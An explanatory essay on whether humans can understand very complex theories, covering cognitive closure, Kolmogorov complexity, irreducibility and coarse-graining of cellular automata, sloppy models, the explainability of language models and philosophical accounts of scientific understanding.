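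Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Nobody can picture one the way they picture a cube, but its corners and edges are easy to count. Sliding a square out of its own plane produces a cube, and sliding a cube in a fourth direction produces a tesseract. The cube's 8 corners count twice, once at the start of the slide and once at the end, which makes 16 corners. Its 12 edges also count twice, and each of the 8 corners traces a new edge as it moves, which makes 32 edges. Anyone who follows this can go on to five dimensions without picturing them, just as Haldane's barnacles could work with their third coordinate without picturing it.

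Much of McGinn's evidence concerns imagination. He writes that thinking about mind and brain confuses him and makes his head spin. Physicists have felt much the same about quantum mechanics, which predicts experimental results extremely accurately, so the feeling can't show that an accurate theory is out of reach. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) states this point in its title. The feeling can also fade. People once found it bizarre that the earth moves, that invisible organisms kill, and that solid objects are mostly empty space.

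Boudry and colleagues also ask whether the pessimists mean the unaided brain or the brain with its usual aids. Humans can't see ultraviolet light, but their instruments can detect it, so it would be odd to say simply that humans are closed to it. To show how easily such a judgement can go wrong, they imagine alien anthropologists visiting the earth 40,000 years ago. Some report that humans evolved among slow, middle-sized objects and will never understand curved spacetime unless their biology changes. Human biology has hardly changed since, and physicists now teach curved spacetime to students.

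If there is a limit, they expect each advance to be harder than the last, with no point at which progress must stop. They conclude that anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery bears the burden of showing that no possible combination of aids, including those nobody has invented, would bring people closer to solving it.

No one could meet that demand, but the optimists couldn't show that some combination will work in every case either. They can point to a long record of success, but a record of the theories people have come to understand would leave out any that they can't. The aliens' mistake shows that people have underestimated human minds before. Showing that those minds have no limits would take a different kind of evidence.

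### Whether stating a question puts its answer within reach

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that anyone who names a question that humans will never answer has started the process that might prove him wrong, by raising "a topic of investigation" (quoted by Boudry and colleagues). Unlike rats, which don't wonder about prime numbers, people who wonder how brains produce experience already have some of the relevant concepts, and can propose answers and criticise them.

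McGinn had considered that someone might see a problem clearly and still be unable to grasp its solution. He imagines a mind in which every idea is a copy of something sensed, as the philosopher David Hume believed of human minds. Such a mind couldn't form the idea of an atom, so it might wonder why ice melts but would never find out. McGinn suggests that children are often in this position, at least for a while.

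Mathematics has firmer examples, which don't depend on the peculiarities of any species. In chess played on boards of any size, anyone who knows the rules can ask whether White can force a win from a given position. Computer scientists have proved that, for any method that always gives the right answer, the number of steps grows roughly exponentially with the size of the board. So a person can fully understand a question and have no prospect of answering it.

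Dennett's objection also doesn't apply to questions that nobody can state. A pessimist can make his claim safer by limiting it to these questions, but it then becomes much harder to test, because he can't give an example.

### Are humans universal explainers?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues against the pessimists that humans are *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that any being could understand. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation. Unlike an adding machine, which can only add, a universal computer can run any program, including one that imitates another computer, if it has enough time and memory. Alan Turing described such a machine in 1936. It uses only a few simple operations, all of which a person can perform with pencil and paper.

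Deutsch also holds that a universal computer could simulate any physical process. If a superior mind is a physical process, a human could in principle follow its thinking step by step and represent any explanation it had. The only remaining differences would be speed and memory, and people can build machines to supply both. Deutsch thinks that insisting on a further difference that no machine could make up amounts to appealing to the supernatural.

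If he is right, the limits of other animals are poor evidence of human limits. Boudry and colleagues suggest that animals may be limited like an adding machine, while human thought can be extended indefinitely, like a universal computer.

Chomsky answers that something infinite can still leave things out. English has infinitely many sentences but doesn't include Greek, and the infinite set of integers doesn't include all the real numbers. These examples count against the idea that endless progress must eventually reach everything. They are less effective against the argument from universality, since an English speaker can learn Greek and a universal computer can imitate very different machines.

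A more serious difficulty is that a person can carry out a program without understanding what it does. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this in 1980 with his *Chinese room*. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols, follows the rules, and passes back answers that a native speaker would accept, but he doesn't understand a word of them.

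Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand language merely because it runs a program. Many philosophers disagree, often because they think the man, the book and the paper together might understand Chinese even though the man alone doesn't. Both sides accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and the objection to Deutsch needs only that. So a person who worked through a superior mind's thoughts by hand might not understand them either, and would then have predictive reproduction without a working grasp.

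She would also need far longer than a lifetime. A neural network that uses a trillion parameters at once performs about two trillion multiplications and additions to produce a single word. If each took her ten seconds and she never slept, that one word would take her more than 600,000 years.

Deutsch could reply that people understand things by guessing at explanations, then criticising and improving the guesses, not by simulation. He sees no built-in limit to this process. He may be right that human creativity has no such limit, but Turing's result doesn't establish it. Nobody has shown that anyone who can execute a program can also find an explanation of it that she can grasp.

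We may learn almost nothing about what humans can actually understand from a proof that they could in principle represent every explanation. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the time and memory a task requires can matter to philosophy as well as to engineering. He discusses a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a table of all possible conversations. Such a machine is possible in principle because the table is finite. But if a conversation has 1,000 typed characters and each could be any of 30, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Knowing that the table could exist in principle therefore gives us almost no information about whether machines can really converse.

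Faster machines don't always make a long calculation practical. If each extra item doubles the time a task takes, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. This limit applies to every mind and machine, so it doesn't by itself put humans at a disadvantage. A different mind would have the advantage if it had a concept that made the long calculation unnecessary and that humans could not form.

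Online debates about universality are often about whether an advanced AI system could solve problems that human civilisation never would, as people solve problems that chimpanzees never will. Defenders of universality deny this, though they accept that such a system might do in a short time what would take mathematicians centuries. Their opponents describe an idea that takes 100,000 pages to write down and has no shorter version, where each page makes sense only to a reader who has most of the others in mind.

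Defenders answer that people can understand *Moby-Dick* without being able to recite it. But a reader of a novel keeps a summary of the earlier chapters in mind, and nobody could summarise the 100,000-page idea. Halford's bar graphs posed the same problem on a much smaller scale, but a statistician could break them into parts on paper. An immortal person with a planet's worth of paper could process the long idea without ever grasping it. If she rebuilt her brain to hold all of it at once, she might grasp it, but it would be doubtful whether an ordinary human had grasped it. Nobody knows whether any important theory is like this.

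### Asking about what nobody can imagine

David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, asks about kinds of knowledge that people can't even conceive of having. The number of cells in a particular dinosaur is not an example, because everyone understands what it would mean to know it, even though nobody ever will. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't answer a question or even have the notion of one. Perhaps humans similarly lack some equally basic mental tool that is needed to understand reality.

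Wolpert thinks such gaps are likely. The brain uses more energy for its weight than almost any other organ, so natural selection should have left people with little more intelligence than their ancestors needed to survive in Africa. A difficulty for this argument is that people have since developed particle physics, which those ancestors did not need. Wolpert's answer is that people with language and capable hands made tools that extended their minds, which helped them make better tools. But he suspects that this process enlarged the abilities people already had without adding new kinds.

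He also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Billions of species have lived on earth, and we can be sure that no species other than ours could fully understand nature. By Laplace's rule of succession, if something has been true in all *n* cases so far, the probability that it will be true in the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion. But the same calculation would show that humans almost certainly can't do algebra, since no other species can. The rule works only if the next case is like the earlier ones, and the dispute is about whether humans are like other animals in this respect.

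In a more original argument, Wolpert suggests that mathematics may capture only a sliver of reality and seem powerful because people can't conceive of the rest. Mathematics has the same form as human language. Every proof is a finite sequence of statements, and every statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Some writers think people are lucky to have a language so well suited to describing the world. Wolpert compares these writers to an ant that can think only in scent trails and is delighted to find that scent trails describe the universe.

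Mathematicians use finite strings to define infinite sets that nobody could write out, and to prove theorems about them. Wolpert answers that such definitions only point to infinite structures, which the mind still doesn't contain. The restriction to finite strings also may not be specific to humans. Any being that can distinguish only a finite number of signals, and has a finite time to send them, in effect communicates in finite strings.

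Wolpert also appeals to a hierarchy of ever more powerful machines. No ordinary program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A machine with an "oracle" that supplied these answers could do so, but it could not answer the same question about machines with the same oracle, and so on without end. The mathematics is sound, but nobody has built such an oracle, so there is no evidence that any mind occupies a higher level than ours.

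One of Wolpert's suggestions for discovering that something is inconceivable to people is to ask a more capable being, such as an extraterrestrial or a future AI system. If it managed to explain what people were missing, then that thing wasn't inconceivable to them after all. Otherwise, they would have only its word and its achievements to go on. Its achievements could still be good evidence, just as a dog can learn that its owner makes the car go without having any idea of an engine.

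Trained neural networks may already contain concepts unfamiliar to people. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram says they can easily have millions of "emergent concepts", most of which correspond to no existing word, while people typically use about 30,000 words. He leaves open whether these concepts would be useful outside the networks in which they arose. The lack of a word doesn't show that a concept is beyond human understanding, since people often have no word for something they could readily learn to recognise.

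### Which forms of the claim survive

Absolute closure would mean that some true theory needs concepts that no human could ever form, with any aids and any amount of time. This remains possible, and the universality argument doesn't rule it out, because that argument establishes at most that people could execute any program. But nobody has established that any particular theory is beyond us in this way. McGinn's case about consciousness is the most detailed attempt, and it depends on a doubtful account of how scientists form new concepts. The comparison with other animals is a reason to take absolute closure seriously, but not to be confident of it.

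Closure within a lifetime is much easier to defend. It requires only a theory that takes longer to learn than anyone lives and has no adequate shorter version, even if humans could grasp every concept in it. Individuals are already close to this position with the largest results of mathematics and physics, and groups may not always be able to understand what no individual can.

Closure to intuition certainly occurs, as anyone who tries to picture a tesseract will find, but it is the least serious form. People can often use a theory well without being able to imagine what it describes, and their intuitions may improve with practice. A theory that would take three centuries of study to understand poses a more serious problem. Someone who has to decide this year whether to rely on it gains little from knowing that she could eventually understand it. She needs a shorter version, or a reason to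 trust it that doesn't depend on understanding it.

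## When a complex system has a theory short enough to grasp

Whether a shorter description exists depends on the system as well as on the person. For the tides at a harbour, 37 curves can replace years of gauge readings, but a list of past lottery numbers almost certainly has no shorter description. *Compression* means replacing a long description with a shorter one that preserves what matters for a stated purpose. The most demanding purpose is to reproduce every detail, and mathematicians know a good deal about when a shorter description can do that.

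### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* *K*(*x*) of a string of symbols *x* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs *x* and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of 10,000 ones in a row, which a one-line program can print. The first million digits of π look random, but their complexity is also low because a short program can calculate them. The shortest program that prints a record of a million coin tosses is almost always about as long as the record itself.

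The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference to *K*(*x*), because a program written in one language can run in another with the help of a translator whose length doesn't depend on *x*. Mathematicians also define *K*(*x*|*y*), the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when the computer already has *y*. This is closer to the situation of someone learning a theory, who already knows something relevant, as the engineer knew what resonance implies for a bridge.

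In *On the intelligibility of the universe* (Chaitin, 2002), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin argues that "comprehension is compression". He treats a theory as a program that calculates observations, and says it explains them only if it is much shorter than they are. Following Leibniz, he argues that if laws could be any length, every set of observations would obey some law, so calling the world lawful would mean nothing.

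Most strings have no short program, which we can prove by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. Compressing one by more than *k* bits requires a program shorter than *n* − *k* bits. There are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 such programs, and each outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be compressed by more than *k* bits. For example, of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, at most 1,023 have a program shorter than 10 bits.

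This means that people have to find out whether a particular system has a short theory, rather than assume that every system does. It doesn't show that most of nature is incompressible, because natural patterns aren't produced by coin tosses.

They also can't always find out whether one exists. Suppose that a program of 10,000 bits could calculate *K* for any string. A programmer could then write a slightly longer program, of perhaps 11,000 bits, that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity is at least a million bits. But by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, which is a contradiction. If the original program were longer than a million bits, the programmer could choose a larger target. So no program can calculate *K* for every string.

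It might seem that a computer could just try every shorter program. But some programs run for ever, and no general method can identify them all, so the computer might never learn whether a program that is still running would eventually print the right string. (Proofs are different, because checking one always comes to an end. In principle a computer could test every text shorter than the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, a length that Romero (2026) gives in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, but there are far too many to try.)

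Showing that a shorter program exists is much easier than proving that none does. Finding one is enough, and ordinary file-compression software does this every day. But according to Chaitin's *Epistemology as Information Theory*, proving that a particular *N*-bit program is the shortest takes a theory of *N* bits. A scientist with an enormous model may therefore still discover a compact one, but if she doesn't, she usually can't prove that none exists.

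### A short rule without a shortcut

Kolmogorov complexity takes no account of how long a program runs. Stephen Wolfram has concentrated on running time instead, using very simple systems called *cellular automata*. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), with a fixed rule for producing the next row. The colour of each new cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells can have eight arrangements, and a rule assigns a colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. This is rule 30:

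| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule gets its number from the bottom row, because 00011110 is 30 in binary. Starting from one black cell, it produces:

```
start    . . . . ■ . . . .
step 1   . . . ■ ■ ■ . . .
step 2   . . ■ ■ . . ■ . .
step 3   . ■ ■ . ■ ■ ■ ■ .
step 4   ■ ■ . . ■ . . . ■
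```

The middle cell at step 2, for instance, is white because the three cells above it are all black. As the process continues, the left side of the pattern settles into stripes, but the right side stays irregular. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's web page *Rule 30*, the middle column passes the standard tests of randomness, and the software package Mathematica used the rule for years to generate random integers.

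Under Rule 128, by contrast, a new cell is black only if all three cells above it are black, so a black stretch loses one cell at each end at every step. A stretch of 1,000 black cells has 1,000 − 2*t* left after *t* steps, until it disappears. Anyone can work out that 200 are left at step 400 by subtracting 800 from 1,000, without drawing the 399 rows before it.

Wolfram spent a long time looking for a similar shortcut for rule 30 and made little progress. That led him to the idea of *computational irreducibility*. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting its behaviour takes almost as many steps of computation as the system itself goes through. He argues that almost every system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple has this property.

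Nobody has proved that rule 30 is irreducible. Wolfram has offered prizes for answers to three questions about its middle column, including whether the column ever starts to repeat. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) shows that the column can't settle on one colour for ever, but leaves open whether it could settle into a longer repeating pattern. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) gives new descriptions of the rule's patterns but doesn't answer the prize questions. For now, the main evidence of irreducibility is that many people have looked for a shortcut and failed to find one.

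A short program can generate the first billion rows of rule 30 from just the eight-bit rule and the number of rows, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny even though they contain an enormous number of cells. As with the Mandelbrot set, a person can know the whole rule without grasping its consequences. To find the colour of the middle cell in the billionth row, she apparently has to calculate most of what comes before.

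Someone who can't calculate what a short theory implies may need a longer one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes this argument about Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rule, but one who can't run it far enough has to learn which larger patterns tend to form and what happens when they meet, which is more to know than the rule itself. Much of chemistry may relate to quantum mechanics in the same way.

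### What remains after zooming out

People rarely want to know the colour of every cell. In 2004, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether a simpler rule might govern an automaton's large-scale behaviour. Their method was *coarse-graining*, which means replacing groups of small parts with single larger ones and discarding some of the detail. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and turned each block into one new cell, using a fixed translation *P*. Then they looked for a new rule *B* that would do for the translated row what the old rule *A* did for the original:

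*P*(*A*ᴺ(*x*)) = *B*(*P*(*x*))

For every starting row *x*, they required that running the old rule for *N* steps and then translating give exactly the same result as translating first and running the new rule once.

Rule 146 is a good example. Its patterns look random, and it belongs to a class of rules that Wolfram suspected of being irreducible. A new cell is black under rule 146 if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and called a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, which has the easy shortcut.

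The reason is simple enough to check by hand. Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in the row above. Those five can come only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So a block is black after three steps exactly when that block and both its neighbours were black at the start, which is rule 128. Changing one cell of the original row can alter the fine pattern arbitrarily far away and arbitrarily many steps later. But if the change leaves every block the same colour, it never affects the blocks' later colours. A person can therefore predict which blocks are black in the millionth row without knowing the colours of the cells between them.

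Coarse-graining can also produce new concepts. Rule 184 is a crude model of one-lane traffic, where a black cell is a car that moves right if the space ahead is free. An observer who records only how many cars each pair of cells contains gets a three-colour automaton. Its colours correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams, which are concepts drivers already use.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules, but some of these versions tell an observer almost nothing. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, and it is the only elementary rule that they regarded as proven irreducible. They reduced it to rule 0, which turns every cell white. This works because rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so a translation that marks only this sequence as black gives an all-white row from the first step onward. *Generalized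 Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) makes the general point that merging all of a system's states into one also passes the usual tests of consistency, but the resulting theory avoids mistakes only because it makes no interesting predictions.

A longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives a better example from outside the elementary rules, a 14-colour automaton that can imitate any other. Its designers had left part of the rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps in a convenient way. By grouping the cells in blocks of two, they obtained a four-colour automaton in which nothing ever changes. It correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure in the original but leaves out everything more complicated. So a system can be irreducible in detail and still have some large-scale features that are easy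 to predict.

Rule 30 was among the 16 rules for which no coarse-graining had been found. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later developed a much faster search and tried every translation between elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, many of which lead only to all-white or all-black rows. They found none for those 16 rules, though larger blocks might still work.

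Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-grained description at some scale. With blocks of seven cells, the table of all possible updates has about two million entries and takes nearly 15 million bits to write out. But a short program can produce it from the original eight-bit rule, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low for its size. In their experiments, the lower the Kolmogorov complexity of a rule table, the more often they could coarse-grain it. They haven't proved the conjecture, which also leaves open how often the description would be worth having.

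*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and argues that irreducibility reflects a failure to identify the right variables. Its example is the air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but the pressure, volume and temperature obey the simple law *pV* = *nRT*. This law correctly describes the gas as a whole, but it doesn't predict where any molecule will go, so it doesn't show that predicting the molecules' motion was easy.

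### Why physics compresses so often

Physicists have found short laws for a wide range of phenomena. In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021), the physicist Daniel Roberts attributes this to *sparsity*, meaning that a theory has far fewer adjustable numbers than experiments it describes. To see his argument, suppose there are 100 tiny magnets in a line, and any group of them, of any size, might interact with its own strength.

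| What the theory allows | Strengths to measure |
|---|---|
| Any group may interact | About 10³⁰ |
| Only pairs interact | 4,950 |
| Only neighbouring pairs interact | 99 |
| All neighbouring pairs interact equally | 1 |

In the first case, a physicist would have to do nearly every possible experiment, because none of the results would help her predict the others. Her theory would be little more than a table of past results. In the last case, one measurement is enough for the whole line, even if it has a million magnets. Real physics is much closer to the last case, because interactions involve only a few particles at a time, happen between neighbours, and have the same strength everywhere. Roberts says that once physicists have measured the charge of the electron, they can predict the result of more or less any experiment with light and matter.

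Roberts also suggests why people find laws of this kind. Human beings are small, local parts of the universe, so they can carry out only local experiments. They could not do an experiment comparing a large fraction of a system's particles at once, and its result would look like noise. Roberts acknowledges that this is speculative. If he is right, physics seems simple partly because people ask the questions that have simple answers.

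Sparsity can't be the whole explanation. Rule 30 meets all of Roberts's conditions, since each cell's next state depends on only three adjacent cells and the rule is the same everywhere. Yet although its law is short, there is apparently no shortcut for predicting the pattern it produces. To explain why people can predict so much, we also have to explain why most of the small details stop mattering.

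Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, studied this in a model of particles that hop along a line. Seven numbers set the chances that a particle stays where it is or moves to one of the six nearest sites. After a single step, an observer who counts the particles at each site can measure all seven. After many steps, the counts depend almost entirely on three combinations of them: the rate at which particles appear or disappear, their average drift, and how quickly they spread out. The standard equation for diffusion uses the same three quantities.

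A simpler case shows how this happens. Suppose one particle moves one site left or right at every step, while another stays put three quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two sites left or right. A single step is enough to tell them apart. But both have an average movement of zero and the same variance, which is the average squared distance moved in a step. After 1,000 steps, each has about a two-thirds chance of being within 32 sites of where it started, and the probabilities of their positions form almost identical bell-shaped curves. An observer who sees only the later positions can hardly tell which rule a particle followed, and doesn't need to know it to predict where such particles will be.

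To measure this effect in general, Machta and colleagues calculated how easily an observer could tell a model from a slightly altered version of itself. If the parameters change by small amounts *dθ*, the distance *ds* between the two versions is

*ds*² = Σ *g*ᵢⱼ *dθ*ᵢ *dθ*ⱼ

The numbers *g*ᵢⱼ form the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to each pair of parameters. Some combinations of parameters are *stiff*, so a small change in them alters the predictions a lot. Others are *sloppy* and can change enormously with hardly any effect. A *sloppy model* has a few stiff combinations and many sloppy ones. In some of the models compared, measuring one of the sloppy combinations would take about ten billion times as much data as measuring the stiffest.

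They found the same pattern in a model of magnetism with 13 parameters. Many of the parameters matter when an observer can see every tiny magnet. If she sees only a widely spaced sample, only two combinations of them still matter, one for temperature and one for the external magnetic field. In both models, the simplicity appears only when the observer can't see the fine detail. This also explains why we can predict how ink spreads through a glass of water without knowing the shape of a water molecule, and why we can't work out that shape by watching the ink.

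### Systems that may keep their details

Physicists can often rely on a wide gap between the scale of the parts and the scale of what they observe. Machta and colleagues point out that other sciences often lack such a gap, so researchers there can't derive a simpler model in the same systematic way. In sickle-cell disease, a change to one letter of a gene alters the shape of a patient's blood cells. In a contract, changing one letter turns "the tenant may now keep a dog" into "the tenant may not keep a dog". Averaging over neighbouring letters would remove the information the reader needs.

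There is also evidence that some complex systems have simple theories. The models that Machta and colleagues found to be sloppy include one of chemical signalling in cells and one of a neural network. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) suggests that the complex world is understandable because simple theories of large-scale behaviour are hidden inside complicated small-scale processes. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Transtrum and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to economics and engineering, and reviews methods for finding the simpler models.

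Even so, a sloppy model may not be easy to understand. If the stiffest combination mixes forty reaction rates, a computer can use it to make predictions, but a biologist may not know what it represents. The diffusion constant is useful to people partly because they can picture what it measures. Sloppiness also depends on the question. A few combinations may determine the average response of a million cells, but a doctor with one unusual patient needs the details that the average leaves out.

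Some incompressible things are also easy to understand. A telephone directory has no short theory, since nobody can calculate the numbers from the names, but it is easy to understand because each entry makes sense on its own. Part of what a language model has learned is probably like this. For example, no law would let anyone derive the capital of Mongolia from the capital of Peru. A system is hard to understand when a great many of its details matter and each one changes the effect of the others, as in Halford's bar graphs but on a much larger scale.

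Nobody knows how much of a large trained network is like that. People who have its parameters can reproduce its output but can't explain it. Roberts thinks this is because the parameters are the wrong variables for understanding the network, just as the positions of molecules are the wrong variables for understanding air pressure.

He expects better ones to exist because of another counting argument. There are 512 possible black-and-white images with nine pixels, and about 10¹⁵⁴ ways to sort them into two classes. If someone chose the sorting at random, no method could do better than memorise the answers it was given and guess at new images. Trained networks do succeed on new images, so their tasks must have some structure that the networks exploit. This is a good argument that the structure exists, but it doesn't show that the structure has a short description or that people would recognise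 it.

### Are explanations and complex systems mismatched?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that looking for such an explanation is bound to fail. Cheng reasons that if people could fully explain a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, they could write down readable rules that describe its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an *expert system*, a kind of program popular in the 1980s that consisted of if-then rules engineers collected from human experts. But expert systems turned out to be much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that rules can't capture everything a language model does, and that its valuable abilities are precisely the ones they leave out.

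Cheng explains this by a "representation mismatch". Human language, logic and mathematics are discrete, he says, because people have to divide the world into separate concepts to think about it. A brain or a language model is continuous, with billions of quantities that all influence one another at once. Describing one with rules is like copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles. Smaller tiles give a better copy but never an exact one, and nobody can be sure that the missing part is unimportant.

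The failure of expert systems doesn't show that trained networks have no short, readable set of rules. The rules people managed to write in the 1980s were too weak, but somebody might still extract better ones from a trained network forty years later. A network running on a digital computer is already a finite list of exact instructions, so a complete set of rules certainly exists. It is still unknown whether a much shorter and more readable set exists.

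The distinction between discrete and continuous doesn't help much either. The diffusion equation is a short string of symbols that describes a continuous process, in which every region constantly affects its neighbours. A computer also stores a network's parameters as finite numbers. If there is a mismatch, it more likely comes from the number of interacting details, which can be too many for people to follow even in a discrete system such as rule 30.

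Cheng also argues that no machine could supply the explanation, because a model can't fully describe itself and a larger model would also need explaining. But people can test an explanation against the network's behaviour without understanding how a person or machine came up with it. The modular-arithmetic network is also a direct counterexample to the claim that valuable abilities are always unexplainable, because researchers explained how it did modular arithmetic, the only thing it could do. That network was small and people already understood its task, so it doesn't show that the largest models will be as easy to explain.

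Cheng makes a stronger argument by citing a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. This follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, provided that no much shorter program produces the same outputs as the model. A short explanation that matched the model on every input would be such a program. So a large network may have no explanation that is short, readable and always correct.

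Cheng asks for complete explanation, however, and hardly any useful theory provides that. The gas law is short and readable, but it becomes inaccurate when a gas is close to turning into a liquid. Engineers use it anyway because they know roughly where it fails. To use a short account of a trained network in the same way, people would need to know which inputs the account gets wrong, and there is no general method for finding them.

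## A rough picture, a working grasp and correct predictions

Before calculating anything, an engineer who uses the gas law well expects a sealed can in a fire to burst, and she distrusts the law when a gas is very cold or very dense. In *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2005) treat this kind of foresight as the mark of understanding. By their criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without exact calculation. For example, they can tell that the pressure will rise without working out that it will reach 3.1 atmospheres. The oceanographer who expects huge tides in the Bay of Fundy meets this criterion, unlike the clerk with the tide formula.

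The idea goes back to the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who wrote in *The Actual Content of Quantum Theoretical Kinematics and Mechanics* (1927) that people believe they understand a theory when they can imagine its experimental results in all simple cases and have checked that it never contradicts itself. His example was Einstein's suggestion that space is finite. This clashes with everyday ideas, but people can work out what they would observe in such a universe, and Heisenberg thought that was enough to understand the idea.

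De Regt and Dieks included the context because scientists differ in what helps them foresee results. Lord Kelvin wanted a mechanical model of everything he studied, and Erwin Schrödinger wanted to visualise what he studied. De Regt and Dieks treat models and pictures as tools that suit some people and periods better than others. The history of gravity fits this view, since physicists learned to foresee the effects of Newton's force without the mechanism his contemporaries had wanted.

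By this criterion, a short description may not be enough for understanding. Nobody can foresee the colours in rule 30's middle column, even though the rule is only eight bits long and anyone can memorise it. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats compression and qualitative foresight as complementary parts of understanding, and suggests that a good chart can provide both.

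People can have foresight about a whole theory and still not understand why one particular thing happened. The philosopher Alison Hills (2016) analyses this second kind of understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose that a bay has large tides because its natural period matches the moon's. On Hills's account, someone who understands why can follow another person's explanation of this and explain it in their own words. They can conclude that the tides will be large when told only that the periods match, and can find the explanation when told only that the tides are large. They can do the same for a similar bay. A pupil who has memorised the sentence "the periods match" knows the right explanation but may have none of these abilities.

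Some philosophers reply that anyone who properly knows a correct explanation has these abilities, so understanding is a kind of knowledge. Both sides agree that the pupil's memorised sentence isn't enough for understanding.

### False models that help

The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no room and don't attract one another. Both assumptions are false of every real gas. In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". She doesn't think scientists need to correct them, because leaving out the ways in which gases differ makes it easier to see what they have in common. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), Barman, Caron and colleagues report de Regt's related argument that if understanding required truth, idealised models could never provide it, and much of past and present science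 would have given people no understanding.

But the user has to know what is false. A later equation by Johannes van der Waals puts back what the ideal law leaves out:

(*p* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*

The term *nb* corrects for the space the molecules take up, and *an*²/*V*² for their attraction to each other. Both corrections are negligible when the gas fills a large volume *V*, so the ideal law works well there, but they matter a great deal when the same amount of gas is squeezed into a small volume. Anyone who took the ideal gas literally would expect that air could be compressed for ever without becoming liquid.

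Older theories of light are a harder case. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that Euclid, Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham described the passage of light through materials quite accurately, although their premises about vision were wrong. Ptolemy had a working grasp of refraction, since he could predict how a ray would bend, but he understood sight poorly. Unlike the engineer with the gas law, he didn't know which of his assumptions were false, so he couldn't tell which conclusions to avoid.

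De Regt's version of the theory has trouble here because it doesn't require truth. In a 2017 book, he wrote that people understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation that is based on an intelligible theory, agrees with the evidence and is consistent. *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that an invented story could meet all these conditions. A storyteller can always make up an account of how the leopard got its spots that fits the leopards people have seen. The best protection is to ask what the story implies about animals nobody has looked at yet.

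### Quantum mechanics at three levels

In the double-slit experiment, a physicist fires electrons one at a time at a barrier with two narrow slits. Each electron makes a single dot on a screen behind the barrier. After thousands of electrons, the dots form stripes like those that overlapping waves produce.

A lay reader who learns from a popular book that each electron "goes through both slits at once" has only a fuzzy understanding. The sentence doesn't help him predict whether the stripes will move closer together when the electrons travel faster. It may even mislead him into thinking that the electron divides between the slits. If it did, detectors placed at the slits should each find part of an electron, but only one of them ever responds, and it finds a whole electron.

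A physics student has learned that a particle of mass *m* and speed *v* has a wavelength λ = *h*/*mv*, where *h* is Planck's constant. If the slits are a distance *d* apart and the screen is a distance *D* away, the gap *s* between stripes is

*s* = λ*D*/*d* = *hD*/*mvd*

For electrons moving at a million metres a second, slits a thousandth of a millimetre apart and a screen one metre away, the gap is about 0.7 millimetres. The student has predictive reproduction, so she can calculate this correctly and still have no idea what to expect before doing the sum. If she slips and gets 0.7 metres, she may not notice the mistake.

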